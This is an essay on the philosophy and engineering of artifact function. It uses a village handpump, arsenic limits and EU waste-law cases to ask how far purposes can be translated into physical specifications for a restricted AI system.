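The India Mark II pump shows that a physical quantity can implicitly assume a use plan. Going by the published size of its cylinder, one stroke lifts at most about 0.4 litres. Delivering the published 0.8 cubic metres an hour from a depth of 30 metres therefore takes about 34 full strokes a minute, and the published 1.8 cubic metres an hour from 10 metres takes about 76. The discharge depends on how somebody works the handle as well as on the pump itself. If most of the users are children who take half strokes, the same pump will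 have a different discharge.

On this theory, functions are relative to plans. Houkes and Vermaas point out that aspirin is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose and a blood thinner for someone who takes a lower dose every day, though the tablet may be the same. They accept that this makes artifacts rather indeterminate, and they reduce the indeterminacy by giving proper use more weight than improvised use.

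A complete ICE statement would be full of human beliefs and testimony, so it could not go into a task for a restricted system. The plan is easier to convert, because the engineer can replace the person at the handle with a force, a stroke length and a rate once she has found out what the villagers can manage.

### Capacities that somebody made on purpose

Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki (2024), in *Artifactual Functions*, come closer to the way engineers write. They work in applied ontology, which builds formal vocabularies for information systems, and they analyse functions through *dispositions*, such as the fragility of a glass. A disposition is *intrinsic* if a thing has it because of its own structure, and *extrinsic* if it depends on something outside the thing. A key's capacity to open a particular lock is extrinsic, because destroying the lock removes that capacity without changing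 the key.

Suppose a potter shapes and dries some clay so that it will hold liquid. This intentional, goal-directed act gives the clay a new capacity, which Toyoshima and his co-authors identify with the pot's function. A pebble that somebody chooses as a paperweight gains no new physical capacity, because it could already hold papers down. It gains only a role, which lasts as long as the intention to use it. They call such an object a *usefact* and, in the 2024 paper, count its role as a function only while somebody is actually using it.

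An engineer can specify a disposition by giving a condition and a result, for example, that water comes out at a certain rate when the handle moves a certain way. She can leave out the clause about an intentional act because it adds nothing she could measure. Malfunction is again a problem, because a capacity that depends on structure disappears when the structure breaks. Toyoshima and colleagues acknowledge the debate about malfunction but don't resolve it.

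Amulets raise the opposite difficulty. Their makers and wearers believe they bring luck, but no physical structure could give them that capacity, so the philosopher Artiga doubts that a theory should require a thing's structure to support its function. In response, Toyoshima and his co-authors borrow the idea of a *placebo capacity* from Koslicki and Massin. An amulet that brings no luck can still subjectively satisfy its wearer's wish for luck, as long as the wearer believes in it.

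Toyoshima and colleagues (2026) now define material artifacts by the new capacities that people intentionally give them, including placebo capacities, instead of by functions. They argue that no theory of function covers screwdrivers, artworks and amulets alike. This matters less for specifying a pump, but it suggests that a thing can be an artifact without being for anything.

### Whether a pump has to be for pumping

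Juvshik defends that suggestion at length. He argues against *function essentialism*, the view that every artifact has some function and that each kind of artifact has a function that all its members have and nothing else has.

Juvshik disputes the claim that every artifact has a function, citing doodles from a dull meeting and spaceships that children build from Lego. People make these things intentionally, but they don't seem to be for anything. Randall Dipert replies, at least for works of art, that the maker's reason for making a thing can count as its function. Juvshik answers with a chair that he might build in the garage to calm down after a quarrel. The chair is for sitting on, and calming down was only his reason for building it. The carpentry calmed him, so it would be odd to hand him the finished chair the next time he was upset.

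The claim about kinds faces simpler counterexamples. Chairs and stools are both for seating one person, so this function cannot distinguish them. Elder, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes avoid the problem by counting only very specific kinds as artifact kinds, such as the Eames desk chair of 1957. On Elder's version, the winged corkscrew is an artifact kind but the corkscrew in general is not. Juvshik objects that this excludes the everyday kinds that made function essentialism attractive.

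A weaker claim is that all members of a kind share a function, even if other things have it too. Bloom describes someone who builds a boat but intends it never to touch water. Simon Evnine replies that the boat still has the usual function of boats, but that the builder's wish to display it suppresses that function. Juvshik disagrees, because the builder could justly protest if anyone launched it. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and it is hard to see what would decide between them. The example of chairs and stools is still enough to refute the original claim.

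Amie Thomasson and Juvshik both look to makers' intentions instead. Makers intend many features, and function may not be the central one. For example, an A-frame cottage needs a steep roof that starts close to the ground, and Peking duck needs a particular preparation. Thomasson notes that even an artifact's name may refer to its appearance, as "zebra crossing" does. Houkes and Vermaas also reject function essentialism because, they argue, functions depend on use plans. They would distinguish artifacts from natural objects by human production, and kinds of artifact from one another by their use plans.

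This gives the engineer another reason to distinguish "a pump" from "something that brings water". A village may want an India Mark II because the local mechanic has the tools for it, and a statement of the pump's function would leave that out. Suppliers' catalogues list the very specific kinds that Juvshik finds unnatural.

### Four awkward cases

The theories disagree most about things that have gone wrong or come about in an unusual way. The table applies each theory to a prototype pump that never lifted any water, a dinner plate under a flowerpot, a handpump with a torn seal, and a chance duplicate of a handpump. The entries give the function each thing would have, except in the last row, which is about kinds. Some entries are inferences from a theory whose supporters have not given a verdict on the case.

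| Account | Prototype that never worked | Plate under a flowerpot | Broken pump | Duplicate with no maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role (Cummins) | none | catching drips | none while broken | lifting water, once in a well |
| Direct proper function (Millikan, Preston, Elder) | none | serving food | lifting water, so it malfunctions | none |
| Derived proper function (Millikan's addition) | lifting water | catching drips is not its proper function | lifting water, so it malfunctions | none |
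| Anyone's intention (Neander) | lifting water | catching drips | lifting water | none until somebody selects it for a use |
| Maker's intention (Baker) | doubtful, since the maker must largely succeed | serving food | lifting water, so it malfunctions | none |
| Use plan (ICE theory) | lifting water, if the designer had good grounds | catching drips, relative to a shared plan | lifting water, by a plan that no longer works | none until somebody has a plan for it |
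| New capacity (disposition-based account) | none | catching drips, while in use | unsettled | lifting water, while in use |
| Intended kind (Thomasson) | a pump only if the design largely succeeded | still a plate | still a pump | not a pump |

The prototype matters most for someone writing a specification, because anyone who specifies a new machine is in the same position as its designer. The engineer has no earlier machine from which to learn what this one is for, and no capacity to measure yet. She has only an aim, which she has to turn into a capacity before any machine has that capacity.

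On a strict reading of the ICE theory, someone who uses a plate as a makeshift pot saucer and never tells anyone cannot justifiably ascribe that function to the plate, because the theory requires the plan for its use to be communicated. This requirement seems too demanding for a private household, although it is reasonable for products that engineers deliver to strangers.

A broken pump is the most useful case for distinguishing the theories. Cummins's theory and the disposition-based account come closest to a physical specification, but they cannot easily explain why the pump counts as defective. The theories that can explain this refer to earlier pumps, makers or plans. Facts about the pump's present structure seem to be the wrong sort of fact to explain it, and the best-known argument against reducing functions to physics starts from this point.

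### The dual-nature argument

Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, presented the argument as the starting point of a research programme at Delft University of Technology. They say that we have two basic ways of describing the world. In one it consists of physical objects that affect each other causally. In the other it consists of agents, mainly human beings, who represent the world and act in it. The argument can be set out in steps:

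1. A technical artifact, meaning one that engineers design, is a physical object that has a function.
2. The concept of function never appears in physical descriptions of the world.
3. A sign of this is that ascribing a function to a thing allows us to judge that it performs well or badly.
4. Judgements of that sort make sense only when we describe the world in terms of agents.
5. So a physical description of an artifact is always incomplete.
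6. A description in terms of agents is incomplete as well, because only a suitable physical structure can realise the function.

The second step is true but proves little on its own. A list of the positions and speeds of molecules doesn't contain the word "temperature" either, yet physicists can explain the temperature of a gas in terms of moving molecules. The argument therefore depends on judgements of good and bad performance, and Baker noted that the laws of physics give no basis for these judgements.

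The fourth step is the most open to dispute. A heart can malfunction although no agent designed it, and Millikan explains this through the history of selection that produced hearts. If she is right, some standards of performance don't depend on agents. But her account doesn't support reducing function to the object itself, because the history that sets the standard is not part of the heart's present structure either. Even if the fourth step is false, a physical description of the artifact alone doesn't specify how it should perform.

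On Franssen's account, as Vaesen reports it, "this is a good drill" means that the drill works properly, and this gives anyone who needs a hole a reason to use it. Calling a stone good makes little sense unless somebody wants it for a practical end, such as cracking a nut. This account helps an engineer because it divides the judgement into a need and a capacity, and only the need is a fact about people. Once she has specified the need, for instance 6,000 litres a day, she can test whether a pump has the capacity to meet it without consulting anyone further.

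Vaesen replies that people want more from artifacts than their function. In the 1920s a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted hair by giving clients a four-minute dose of X-rays to the face, often once a week for several months. It also caused skin cancer. Manufacturers have their own purposes too. In 1986 the British firm W&T Avery replaced a shop scale with a model that did the same job with four main components instead of eight, so that it would be easier to assemble. The new scale's structure therefore reflects an intention that had nothing to do with weighing.

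Someone could answer that safety is part of a hair remover's function. Vaesen argues that the Tricho System and a modern razor would then have different functions, and since each is good at its own, we would have no grounds for calling the razor better. The alternative is to say that the Tricho System's function was safe hair removal, which it could not perform. He finds this awkward, but it seems acceptable, since failed prototypes may well have functions they cannot perform. His other argument is stronger. A razor must also not electrocute its user or be as loud as an aeroplane, and nobody could write every such requirement into its function because the list never ends.

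Vaesen regards his criticism as an addition to the dual-nature thesis, and it leaves the argument intact. But it makes the engineer's work harder, because a correct translation of "supplies the village with water" covers only one of the things the villagers want from the pump. They may also want to repair it themselves, or to sleep through the early morning.

Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, praises the project but questions the dual-nature thesis. He asks why artifacts should have only two natures, when they have chemical, structural and dynamic characteristics on one side and intentions, uses and adaptations on the other. He also prefers the word "character" to "nature", because none of the historical senses of "nature" seems to fit. Both suggestions might improve the wording, but dividing the two sides more finely doesn't make functions physical.

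He also asks whether the thesis just continues Descartes's division between mind and body, and so inherits the objections to it. Kroes and Meijers can answer that they distinguish two ways of describing things and don't claim that the world contains two substances. A physicalist could still argue that if human purposes are physical states of human beings, an artifact's function might be physical too, although it would depend partly on physical states in people's heads.

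### What "reduces to physics" can mean

The claim that functions reduce to physics can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The strongest version is that the object alone fixes its function, so two physically identical objects must have the same function. Baker's chance stop sign is a counterexample if one shares her view of it. Aspirin is a counterexample that doesn't depend on a strange origin, since two tablets from the same bottle can serve different purposes in the same household.

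Malfunction also counts against the claim. Suppose a village pump is so worn that it delivers only a trickle, and a gardener builds an exact copy, wear included, to drip water onto seedlings. The village pump is broken, but the copy works perfectly. Since the two are physically identical, their physical makeup alone cannot determine whether either is faulty.

Cummins might say that the two pumps would have the same function if they were installed in the same well and considered under the same analysis. But that answer depends on the well and the analysis, neither of which is part of the pump. The pump alone fixes its range of capacities, but not which of them is its function.

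A broader claim is that functions reduce to the object together with its makers, users and history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Houkes and Vermaas hold a view close to this. They think an artifact's function could not differ unless its physical makeup, or the beliefs or actions of its designers or users, also differed. If people are entirely physical, a complete physical description of the pump, the village and the factory would then fix the pump's function.

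Whether beliefs and intentions reduce to physical states is an old dispute in the philosophy of mind, and studying artifacts will not settle it. The outcome hardly matters for a restricted system. If the reduction succeeds, the system could in principle learn what the pump is for from physics alone, but only by representing the villagers' brains and behaviour in great detail. It would then contain an extremely thorough human model, so Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal would fail, even though a philosopher could count the result as a success for physicalism.

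The most modest claim is that anything meeting a certain physical specification will do a particular job in particular conditions. For the village, the engineer might require a device that raises at least 0.8 cubic metres of water an hour from 30 metres, when a lever receives 75 watts at 34 strokes a minute. She claims only that whatever meets this specification will bring up enough water there, not that the specification defines "pump". An electric pump would fail it, and a device that met it might be useless in the next village, where the well is deeper. She can defend her claim without deciding which theory of function is correct.

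This weaker sort of reduction is often possible because most machines work through physical capacities. It is impossible for the water tokens, which work only because people accept them. The reduction also depends on the setting staying much as it was when the engineer described it. If the village grows or the water table falls, the device can still meet the specification while people go short of water, and nothing in the physical terms would show that the job had changed.

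The engineer can also use the theories as a checklist for working out what she is testing for, before she sets tolerances and acceptance tests. She can use Cummins's account to specify where the system ends and which of its capacities she means, the ICE theory to ask how people will work the handle, and Vaesen's examples to ask what they want besides water.

History is useful to her in a different way, as evidence that a specification is sufficient. When she orders another India Mark II, she gets a pump whose makers have corrected the faults found over decades of use, even if her specification mentions none of those faults. An AI system that searches for the best device meeting the same figures may find one with no such history. That device would be safe to install only to the extent that the written specification, or some later inspection, had ruled out everything the villagers would object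 to.

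## Turning a function into a physical specification

Buyers of a machine that hasn't been built yet have no field experience with it, so they have to rely on the specification. Engineers usually write one in stages, starting with a need, dividing it into functional requirements, and attaching a quantity and a tolerance to each. Then they produce a drawing and agree on an acceptance test. The village's engineer needs to know which stages involve people, because she has to finish those before she gives the task to a restricted system.

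### From a need to a set of requirements

NASA's *4.1 Stakeholder Expectations Definition*, a chapter of the agency's handbook for systems engineers, describes how to turn the expectations of customers and users into a complete set of "shall" statements. The handbook reserves "shall" for requirements and "will" for facts or declarations. So the engineer might write that the pump *shall* deliver at least 0.5 litres a second, and that the water *will* stand 20 metres below the spout. She can also state some facts about people without mentioning them. For example, she can specify how much power the villagers can supply by writing "The handle will receive at most 75 watts."

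Choosing the requirements is harder than wording them. In axiomatic design, a method developed by the engineer Nam Suh, designers break a customer's needs down into independent functional requirements. *A Deep Dive into Axiomatic Design* (2026) warns that a designer who thinks too abstractly may end up with a single coarse requirement that only repeats the customer's story. "Supply the village with water" would be too coarse in this way. "Raise water from the well" and "keep dirty surface water out of the well" are better because the engineer can change how she meets one without affecting the other. "Have a lever" is too specific because it names a means. Some wishes need no separate requirement. A customer who wants a flying object also wants it to land, but landing follows from controlling the lift.

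Mistakes at this stage are the hardest to correct. According to *From Requirements to Design Specifications*, even the best solution is unacceptable if the designers have formulated the problem wrongly, but a mediocre solution to the right problem may be acceptable. Some checks require no knowledge of people. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) treats a need as a logical formula that represents an outcome somebody wants, and requires each formula to obey the rules of its language before the set counts as verified. A program could check that, but it would accept "the village needs a pump three kilometres from the nearest house", and only somebody who had talked to the villagers would recognise the mistake.

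Engineers have traditionally done this talking in interviews, and some now use language models to help. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) investigates whether a model can infer what people intend but have trouble putting into words. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) go further and have a model infer requirements that nobody stated. They tried it on twelve interviews about cybersecurity operations and linked each requirement to a transcript excerpt so that readers could trace it. A tool like this might well reveal that the villagers never mentioned spare parts or whether a child can work the handle, but Kumar and Garrabrant rule out this sort of help.

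### The pump in numbers

Suppose the village has 50people, far fewer than in the India Mark II's published figures, and each wants 50 litres a day, enough for drinking, cooking and washing. Together they need 2,500 litres a day. At 0.5 litres a second, pumping that much takes 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

The power needed to lift the water is the product of its density, the acceleration due to gravity, the discharge and the height:

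P = ρ × g × Q × h = 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.0005 × 20 ≈ 98 watts

Q is in cubic metres per second. A pump also loses power to friction and leakage, so one that is 50 per cent efficient needs about 196 watts of input.

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 | people |
| Water per person | 50 litres a day | people |
| Daily volume | 2,500 litres | arithmetic |
| Discharge | 0.5 litres a second | people, who decide how long they will wait |
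| Pumping time | 5,000 seconds | arithmetic |
| Lift | 20 metres | the site, and the choice of where to put the spout |
| Density of water, gravity | 1,000 kg/m³, 9.81 m/s² | physics |
| Hydraulic power | 98 watts | physics, for that discharge and lift |
| Efficiency | 50 per cent | the machine |
| Input power | 196 watts | arithmetic |

Density and gravity are the only values that physics supplies by itself, but physics also fixes how the other values depend on each other. Raising 2,500 litres by 20 metres takes about 490 kilojoules, or 981 at the pump's efficiency, however quickly it is done. The pump needs 196 watts only because the villagers want the job done in 83 minutes. That power is more than two and a half times what one person can sustain at a handle. If the villagers accept 75 watts, the same pump needs about three hours and forty minutes.

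Even the lift, which looks like the most plainly physical entry in the table, needs a range rather than a single figure, because the water level drops in the dry season. At a lift of 25 metres, the same discharge needs 245 watts. How much of the range the pump must cover depends on whether the village has another water source in the dry months.

### "Clean" as a concentration

The engineer can replace "clean" with a limit for each contaminant. Arsenic is a good test case because it occurs naturally in many groundwaters and people can't see or taste it. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* gives a guideline value of 10 micrograms a litre for arsenic (WHO 2022). A new edition has since replaced that one, but the update on chemicals that Water Online (2026) describes concerns pesticides used against disease-carrying insects, so the arsenic figure apparently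 stands.

WHO calls the value of 10 provisional because of limits on what treatment can remove and what laboratories can measure (WHO, 2018). The health data alone would support a lower figure, so 10 does not mark the point where water becomes unsafe. Canada set the same limit in 2006. Government of Canada's *Draft Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality, Arsenic* explains that the existing limit is based on rates of lung, bladder and liver cancer, but also takes practical limitations into account. In 2025, the Canadian government consulted on changing it. Bangladesh, where low-arsenic water is often harder to find, has a national limit of 50.

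The concentration is a physical quantity, but people chose the threshold as a compromise between cancer risk, cost and the laboratory equipment of the time. It also reflects an assumption about cooking, since WHO notes that drinking water contributes more arsenic where soups are a staple. Someone who drinks two litres of water a day at the limit takes in 20 micrograms of arsenic, or 30 if they also eat a litre of it as soup. A restricted system could test water against the limit, but it could not tell when a change of diet called for a different limit.

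The engineer also has to decide what the limit applies to. An ordinary handpump delivers whatever arsenic is in the well, so a better pump won't make the water "clean". The limit belongs in the requirements for the site and depth of the well, or for a filter.

### Drawings, tolerances and acceptance tests

Once the quantities are settled, a designer can draw every part with its dimensions. No workshop makes a part exactly to size, so each dimension has a tolerance, the deviation that an inspector will accept. The inspector can easily apply a tolerance without knowing what the part is for, and may therefore accept a part that won't work or reject one that would.

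Take the ten connecting rods, each 3 metres long. Suppose the drawing allows each rod to be 2 millimetres too long or too short, and that the piston at the bottom of its stroke clears the valve below it by 15 millimetres. A rod that is 5 millimetres short fails inspection. If somebody fitted it anyway, the piston would run 5 millimetres higher and nobody would ever notice. Now suppose that all ten rods are 2 millimetres too long. Every one passes, but together they are 20 millimetres too long, and the piston hits the valve. (Installers of the India Mark II avoid this by cutting the top rod to length at the well, so a person with a hacksaw corrects what the tolerances missed.)

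The engineer can replace "working" with an acceptance test for the whole machine. She might require the pump to deliver an average of at least 0.5 litres a second over ten minutes, on a test rig that simulates a lift of 20 metres and supplies 196 watts. A pump that delivers 0.49 fails, even though the villagers would need less than two extra minutes of pumping each day. She has to set some threshold, although nothing in the pump's behaviour changes at 0.5.

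"Reliable" is harder, because it concerns pumps that have not broken yet. At 5,000 seconds a day, a pump runs for about 507 hours a year, which a laboratory can reproduce in three weeks of continuous running. Suppose the village wants each pump to have at least a 95 per cent chance of lasting the year. If the true chance is p, the probability that n pumps all survive the test is pⁿ. With 45 pumps and p at 0.95, this is just under 10 per cent, so a buyer who requires all 45 to survive will rarely accept a type of pump that falls short. If the village accepts a 90 per cent chance, 22 pumps are enough.

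The manufacturer will see this test differently, because it can reject good pumps. A type of pump with a 99 per cent chance of surviving the year is better than the village asked for, yet at least one of 45 will break in about 36 per cent of such tests. A more lenient test would reject fewer good pumps but accept more bad ones. Someone has to decide which mistake matters more, and the decision affects whoever pays for the test and whoever has to walk an hour for water when a pump fails. More measurements would make both mistakes rarer, but they would not determine how to balance one against the other.

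Counting breakdowns may not measure what the village cares about. A pump that breaks once a year and takes three days to mend is out of action for three days a year. One that breaks every five years and takes a month to mend does better in the test, but is out of action for an average of six days a year. SEBoK's *Stakeholder Requirements Definition*, from an online guide to systems engineering, describes system requirements as both the basis of verification and the reference for acceptance by stakeholders. If a requirement counts the wrong thing, the mistake can therefore pass every later check, because each check refers back to that requirement.

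### Gero's functions, behaviours and structures

Design researchers have tried to make this conversion systematic, partly so that computers could help with it. Gero (1990), in *Design Prototypes*, set out one of the best-known models. He argues that designers generally can't go straight from a function to a description of the thing that will perform it. The exception is looking up a ready-made part in a catalogue, which he does not count as designing. Otherwise they have to go by way of behaviour:

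1. In *formulation*, they turn the function into expected behaviours. For a window that should provide daylight, one of these is transmitting light.
2. In *synthesis*, they choose a structure, such as panes and a frame, that they think will behave this way.
3. In *analysis*, they work out how the structure would actually behave, for example how much light gets through.
4. In *evaluation*, they compare the actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.
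5. In *reformulation*, they revise the expected behaviour, and sometimes the function, if no adjustment to the structure brings the two together.
6. Finally they produce a *description*, in drawings and notes, from which somebody can build the thing.

For the village, the expected behaviour is 0.5 litres a second from 20 metres. Suppose the structure is an India Mark II handpump. At this depth, a full stroke of about 0.4 litres takes about 78 joules. A comfortable 40 strokes a minute gives 0.26 litres a second, roughly half of what the engineer expected. She can choose a different structure, such as an electric pump, or she can reformulate by accepting 0.25 litres a second and having the villagers pump for nearly three hours a day. Reformulating changes what the village gets, so she has to ask the villagers.

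People are therefore involved in Gero's model when the client supplies the functions, and again in formulation and reformulation. The calculations in analysis are pure physics, but Gero points out that somebody must already have decided which behaviours to calculate. If nobody asks how loud the pump is, the evaluation leaves out noise, and a pump that wakes the village can pass. A restricted system could take over synthesis and analysis, provided it was given a complete list of behaviours.

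### Verbs acting on flows

Gero's model leaves the function itself in the client's words. In 2000 Stone and Wood, in *Development of a Functional Basis for Design*, proposed a standard vocabulary for it. They write every function as a verb acting on a flow, and every flow is a material, a form of energy or a signal. Their list has 32 basic verbs in eight classes. Two years later Wood, Stone and colleagues, in *A Functional Basis for Engineering Design*, merged it with work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. (Engineers often cite the merged version under the name of another of its authors, J. Hirtz.)

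A designer who uses the vocabulary starts by drawing the product as a black box, with flows going in and coming out. She then follows each flow through the box, writes down every operation on it as a chain, and joins the chains into one diagram. For a handpump, one chain is *import human energy*, *convert human energy to mechanical energy* and *transmit mechanical energy*. Another is *import liquid*, *transport liquid* and *export liquid*.

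Stone and Wood illustrate the benefits of a standard vocabulary with a hot-air popcorn popper. A design team without the vocabulary described the popper with 25 sub-functions. One of these, "heat resistors", describes a solution rather than a function because it assumes that the popper contains resistors. The team also listed "store butter" twice, where the standard vocabulary distinguishes storing a solid from storing a liquid. Stone and Wood's own description needs 21 sub-functions and avoids both faults. The comparison covers only one product, and Stone and Wood invented the vocabulary, so it doesn't show that other designers would do as well.

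The method refers to people mainly at the start, because customers' needs determine the flows and the boundary of the box. The bit of a power screwdriver counts as an input rather than a part because customers want to change bits. Stone and Wood specify the motor's output as torque rather than speed because customers mostly want to drive screws easily. The vocabulary also includes *human* as both a kind of material, such as a hand on a switch, and a kind of energy. The engineer could replace human energy with "mechanical energy, 75 watts", but she would then have to state separately that the lever must be at a height a person can reach.

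*Signal* is harder to replace. Stone and Wood accept that every signal is physically a flow of material or energy, but they class signals separately because signals carry information. A red lamp on an electric pump emits light even if nobody knows what red means. If the engineer writes only *export energy*, a designer could meet that specification with a lamp inside the casing, where nobody can see it.

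The word "waste" disappears, since water that runs into a bucket and water that runs across the concrete are both *export liquid*. This helps someone avoid purpose words, but the engineer must then say which outlet counts. Commercial software uses functions in a similar form. iTwin.js' *Functional Models and Elements*, part of the documentation for an engineering software library, describes a "Functional Pump" with attributes for the fluid flow a process requires. Designers later link it to the physical pump that performs its function.

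A function in the engineer's sense requires more than an input and an output. Kroes (2012) observes in *Technical artefacts* that a mathematical function merely relates the two, whereas a device with a technical function *ought* to turn the input into the output. Written requirements express this "ought" with the word "shall".

### Function inside and outside the device

Engineers use the word "function" in several ways. According to *Two ontology driven formalisations* (2021), its meaning changed back and forth even within the work of Gero and his collaborators. In *Function in Device Representation*, Chandrasekaran and Josephson (2000) tried to make the different meanings precise instead of looking for one true meaning. They mainly distinguish between describing a function by what happens in the device and describing it by what happens around the device.

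Their example is an electric buzzer. On a device-centred description, its function is to make a sound come from one box when somebody closes the switch on another. On an environment-centred description, its function is to let a visitor tell the person in the house that someone is at the door. Somebody could have written the second description before the buzzer was invented, and a device that flashed a light indoors would also satisfy it.

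A device achieves something in its surroundings only if it is connected to them in the right way. Chandrasekaran and Josephson call this connection the *mode of deployment*, which covers where the device goes, what it is attached to and what users do to it. If a device D, deployed in a certain way in surroundings W, causes a set of conditions F to hold there, then D has the *role* F, as the moon has a role in the tides. If somebody also wants F to hold, then F is a *function* of D. They say that all prediction can be done in terms of roles, which suggests that the builders of a restricted system could let it reason about roles without telling it what anyone wants.

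To show that the device-centred description is good enough, the engineer has to derive the environment-centred one from it. For the pump, she has to get from "water leaves the spout at 0.5 litres a second when the shaft receives 196 watts" to "50 people can collect 2,500 litres a day". The derivation requires a model of the well, a source of power for 5,000 seconds a day, and villagers who bring their buckets during that time. For the buzzer, it requires a shared convention about what the sound means. Chandrasekaran and Josephson also require her to show that the surroundings alone would not have produced the result, so that water supplied by rain is not attributed to the pump. And they want the device to be, in some sense, the simplest that would work.

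On this account, a specification involves people only through the intention and the parts of the deployment that depend on users. Once the engineer has fixed both, she can hand over a description entirely in terms of the device. But Chandrasekaran and Josephson point out that whoever makes this conversion has already solved part of the design problem. This rules out some possible designs. A client who has settled on a switch and a sound, for example, will not get a proposal for a flashing light.

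### Too narrow and too broad

A translation is too narrow if it excludes a design that would serve the purpose better. The village's requirement of 0.5 litres a second at the pump has this fault. A small solar pump using only 55 watts could raise the 2,500 litres over five hours, at about 0.14 litres a second, and store them in a tank. The villagers could then fill their buckets from the tank as fast as they liked, without pumping. But the solar pump would fail the acceptance test. The engineer could allow it by requiring the 0.5 litres a second at the tap and leaving open how the water gets there.

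Copying an existing design into the specification does the same. UNICEF's entry for the India Mark II lists riser pipes with a nominal diameter of 32 millimetres. A later model, the India Mark III, has wider pipes so that mechanics can draw the piston up through them without lifting the whole column out of the well. The wider pipes are heavier and cost more, but a village far from a repair crew might accept that. A buyer who had specified 32 millimetres would have to reject the newer pump.

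This failure shows up in paperwork, if at all. Bids come in high, or an inspector rejects something that the users would have liked. Human suppliers sometimes write back to suggest changing the requirements. A system that searches only among designs meeting the specification would never produce the solar pump, so nobody would see a rejected design that might lead them to question the specification.

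A translation is too broad if something can meet every numerical requirement and still be useless or dangerous. The requirements for the pump so far don't specify where the spout is, so a pump with its spout three metres up a wall could pass. They limit the arsenic in the well but not the lead that a brass fitting might add on the way up. A human designer would avoid the high spout without thinking about it, but an automated search is more likely to produce such a design because the requirements allow it.

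People can make this mistake on a huge scale without machines. In Bangladesh, from the 1970s, the government and aid agencies promoted shallow tubewells with handpumps because ponds and rivers carried cholera and other diseases. The wells gave water with far fewer germs, which was what "clean" meant to the planners. Standard tests at the time did not include arsenic. In the 1990s it became clear that tens of millions of people were drinking water with too much of it. The pumps worked and the wells met the requirements people had set. The fault eventually became apparent when users developed diseases that can take ten years or more to appear.

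So a specification that is too broad tends to do more harm than one that is too narrow, and the harm tends to appear later. Adding a limit for every danger discovered would produce a list with no natural end, as Vaesen found with razors, and each new limit may exclude something good. For example, a limit on brass fittings would keep out lead, but it would also exclude lead-free brass. The engineer can avoid this by limiting the lead in the water at the spout, but she must then know how much lead a child can safely drink.

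An older approach is to back up the numbers with a condition stated in human terms. Gero reprints a law of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, which condemned a builder to death if his house collapsed and killed the householder. The law gives no thickness for the walls, so it covers every way a house can collapse, including those no inspector has thought of. But it applies only after somebody has died, and it gives the builder no figure to work to.

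## Waste and medicine: how law defines a category by purpose

An inspector today has to decide in advance whether a heap of stone needs a landfill permit, or whether a shop may sell a capsule without a licence, whereas Hammurabi's judges could wait until a house fell down. The inspector's decision may also have to survive a challenge in court. Lawmakers would therefore gain a lot from purely physical definitions of "waste" and "medicine". They have tried lists of materials and descriptions of biological effects, and the results are good evidence of how far such words can be translated into physical terms.

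### Waste and the holder's intentions

The European Union's Waste Framework Directive (text available from the UN Environment Programme) defines waste as anything that its holder discards, intends to discard or must discard. The definition doesn't mention what the thing is made of. The previous law, *Directive 2006/12/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), also required the thing to fall into one of sixteen categories listed in an annex, but the last category covered any material that the other fifteen had missed, so the list excluded nothing. Legislators dropped the list from the definition in 2008.

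A factory that sells its leftovers isn't discarding them, so the directive has a rule for by-products. Something left over from a production process is a by-product, and not waste, if it meets four conditions:

- Somebody is certain to use it.
- They can use it directly, with no more processing than is normal in the industry.
- It arises as an integral part of the production process.
- The use is lawful and does no overall harm to the environment or human health.

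Waste also stops being waste if, after recycling or some other recovery operation, it has a specific use, there is a market or demand for it, it meets the technical requirements for that use, and using it does no overall harm. For scrap steel, a 2011 EU regulation expresses some of these conditions as numbers. For example, foreign material such as earth, glass and rubber may make up no more than 2 per cent of the scrap by weight, which a scrapyard can check with a balance. This limit is a good substitute for "useful to a steelworks" because steelworks have wanted much the same from scrap for a long time.

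Most disputes are about the word "discard". In 1994 a Finnish company, Palin Granit, applied for a licence to run a granite quarry. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the stone, about 50,000 cubic metres a year, would be left over, and the company planned to store it next door until somebody wanted it for gravel or fill. The licence was valid only if the leftover stone was not waste, because the municipal board that granted it had no power to license a landfill. The company pointed out that the stone had the same mineral composition as the rock it came from and posed no danger to anyone.

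In *Palin Granit Oy and Vehmassalon kansanterveystyön kuntayhtymän hallitus* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that leftover stone from a granite quarry was waste. The court considered whether the company had set out to produce the stone and how likely anyone was to reuse it without further processing. It found the stone's composition, harmlessness and place of storage irrelevant. The company was trying to produce as little of the stone as possible. Builders might one day use some of it for embankments and breakwaters, but the company would have to store it indefinitely until then, so the court inferred that the company intended or was required to discard it. The same stone might not have been classed as waste if the company had had firm orders for all of it.

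Shell won a similar argument about diesel. In September 2006 it delivered a shipload to a customer in Belgium, but the diesel had mixed with residue in the ship's tanks of methyl tertiary butyl ether, a petrol additive. The mixture's flashpoint, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, was too low for the customer to sell it as diesel fuel, and the customer's environmental permit did not allow it to store the mixture. Shell took the diesel back and shipped it to the Netherlands, where prosecutors charged the company with moving waste illegally. Gard, a marine insurer, reports that Dutch authorities had brought other criminal cases on the same reasoning, that fuel has been discarded if a buyer rejects it.

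In *Joined Cases C-241/12 and C-242/12* (2013), the CJEU decided that the diesel was not waste, provided that Shell meant to blend it and put it back on the market, which the Dutch court had to check. The customer had not discarded the diesel, because returning goods for a refund is not discarding them. Shell could have sold the mixture as it was for nearly the price of clean diesel. The court treated that as helpful but not decisive evidence, since it did not show what Shell intended.

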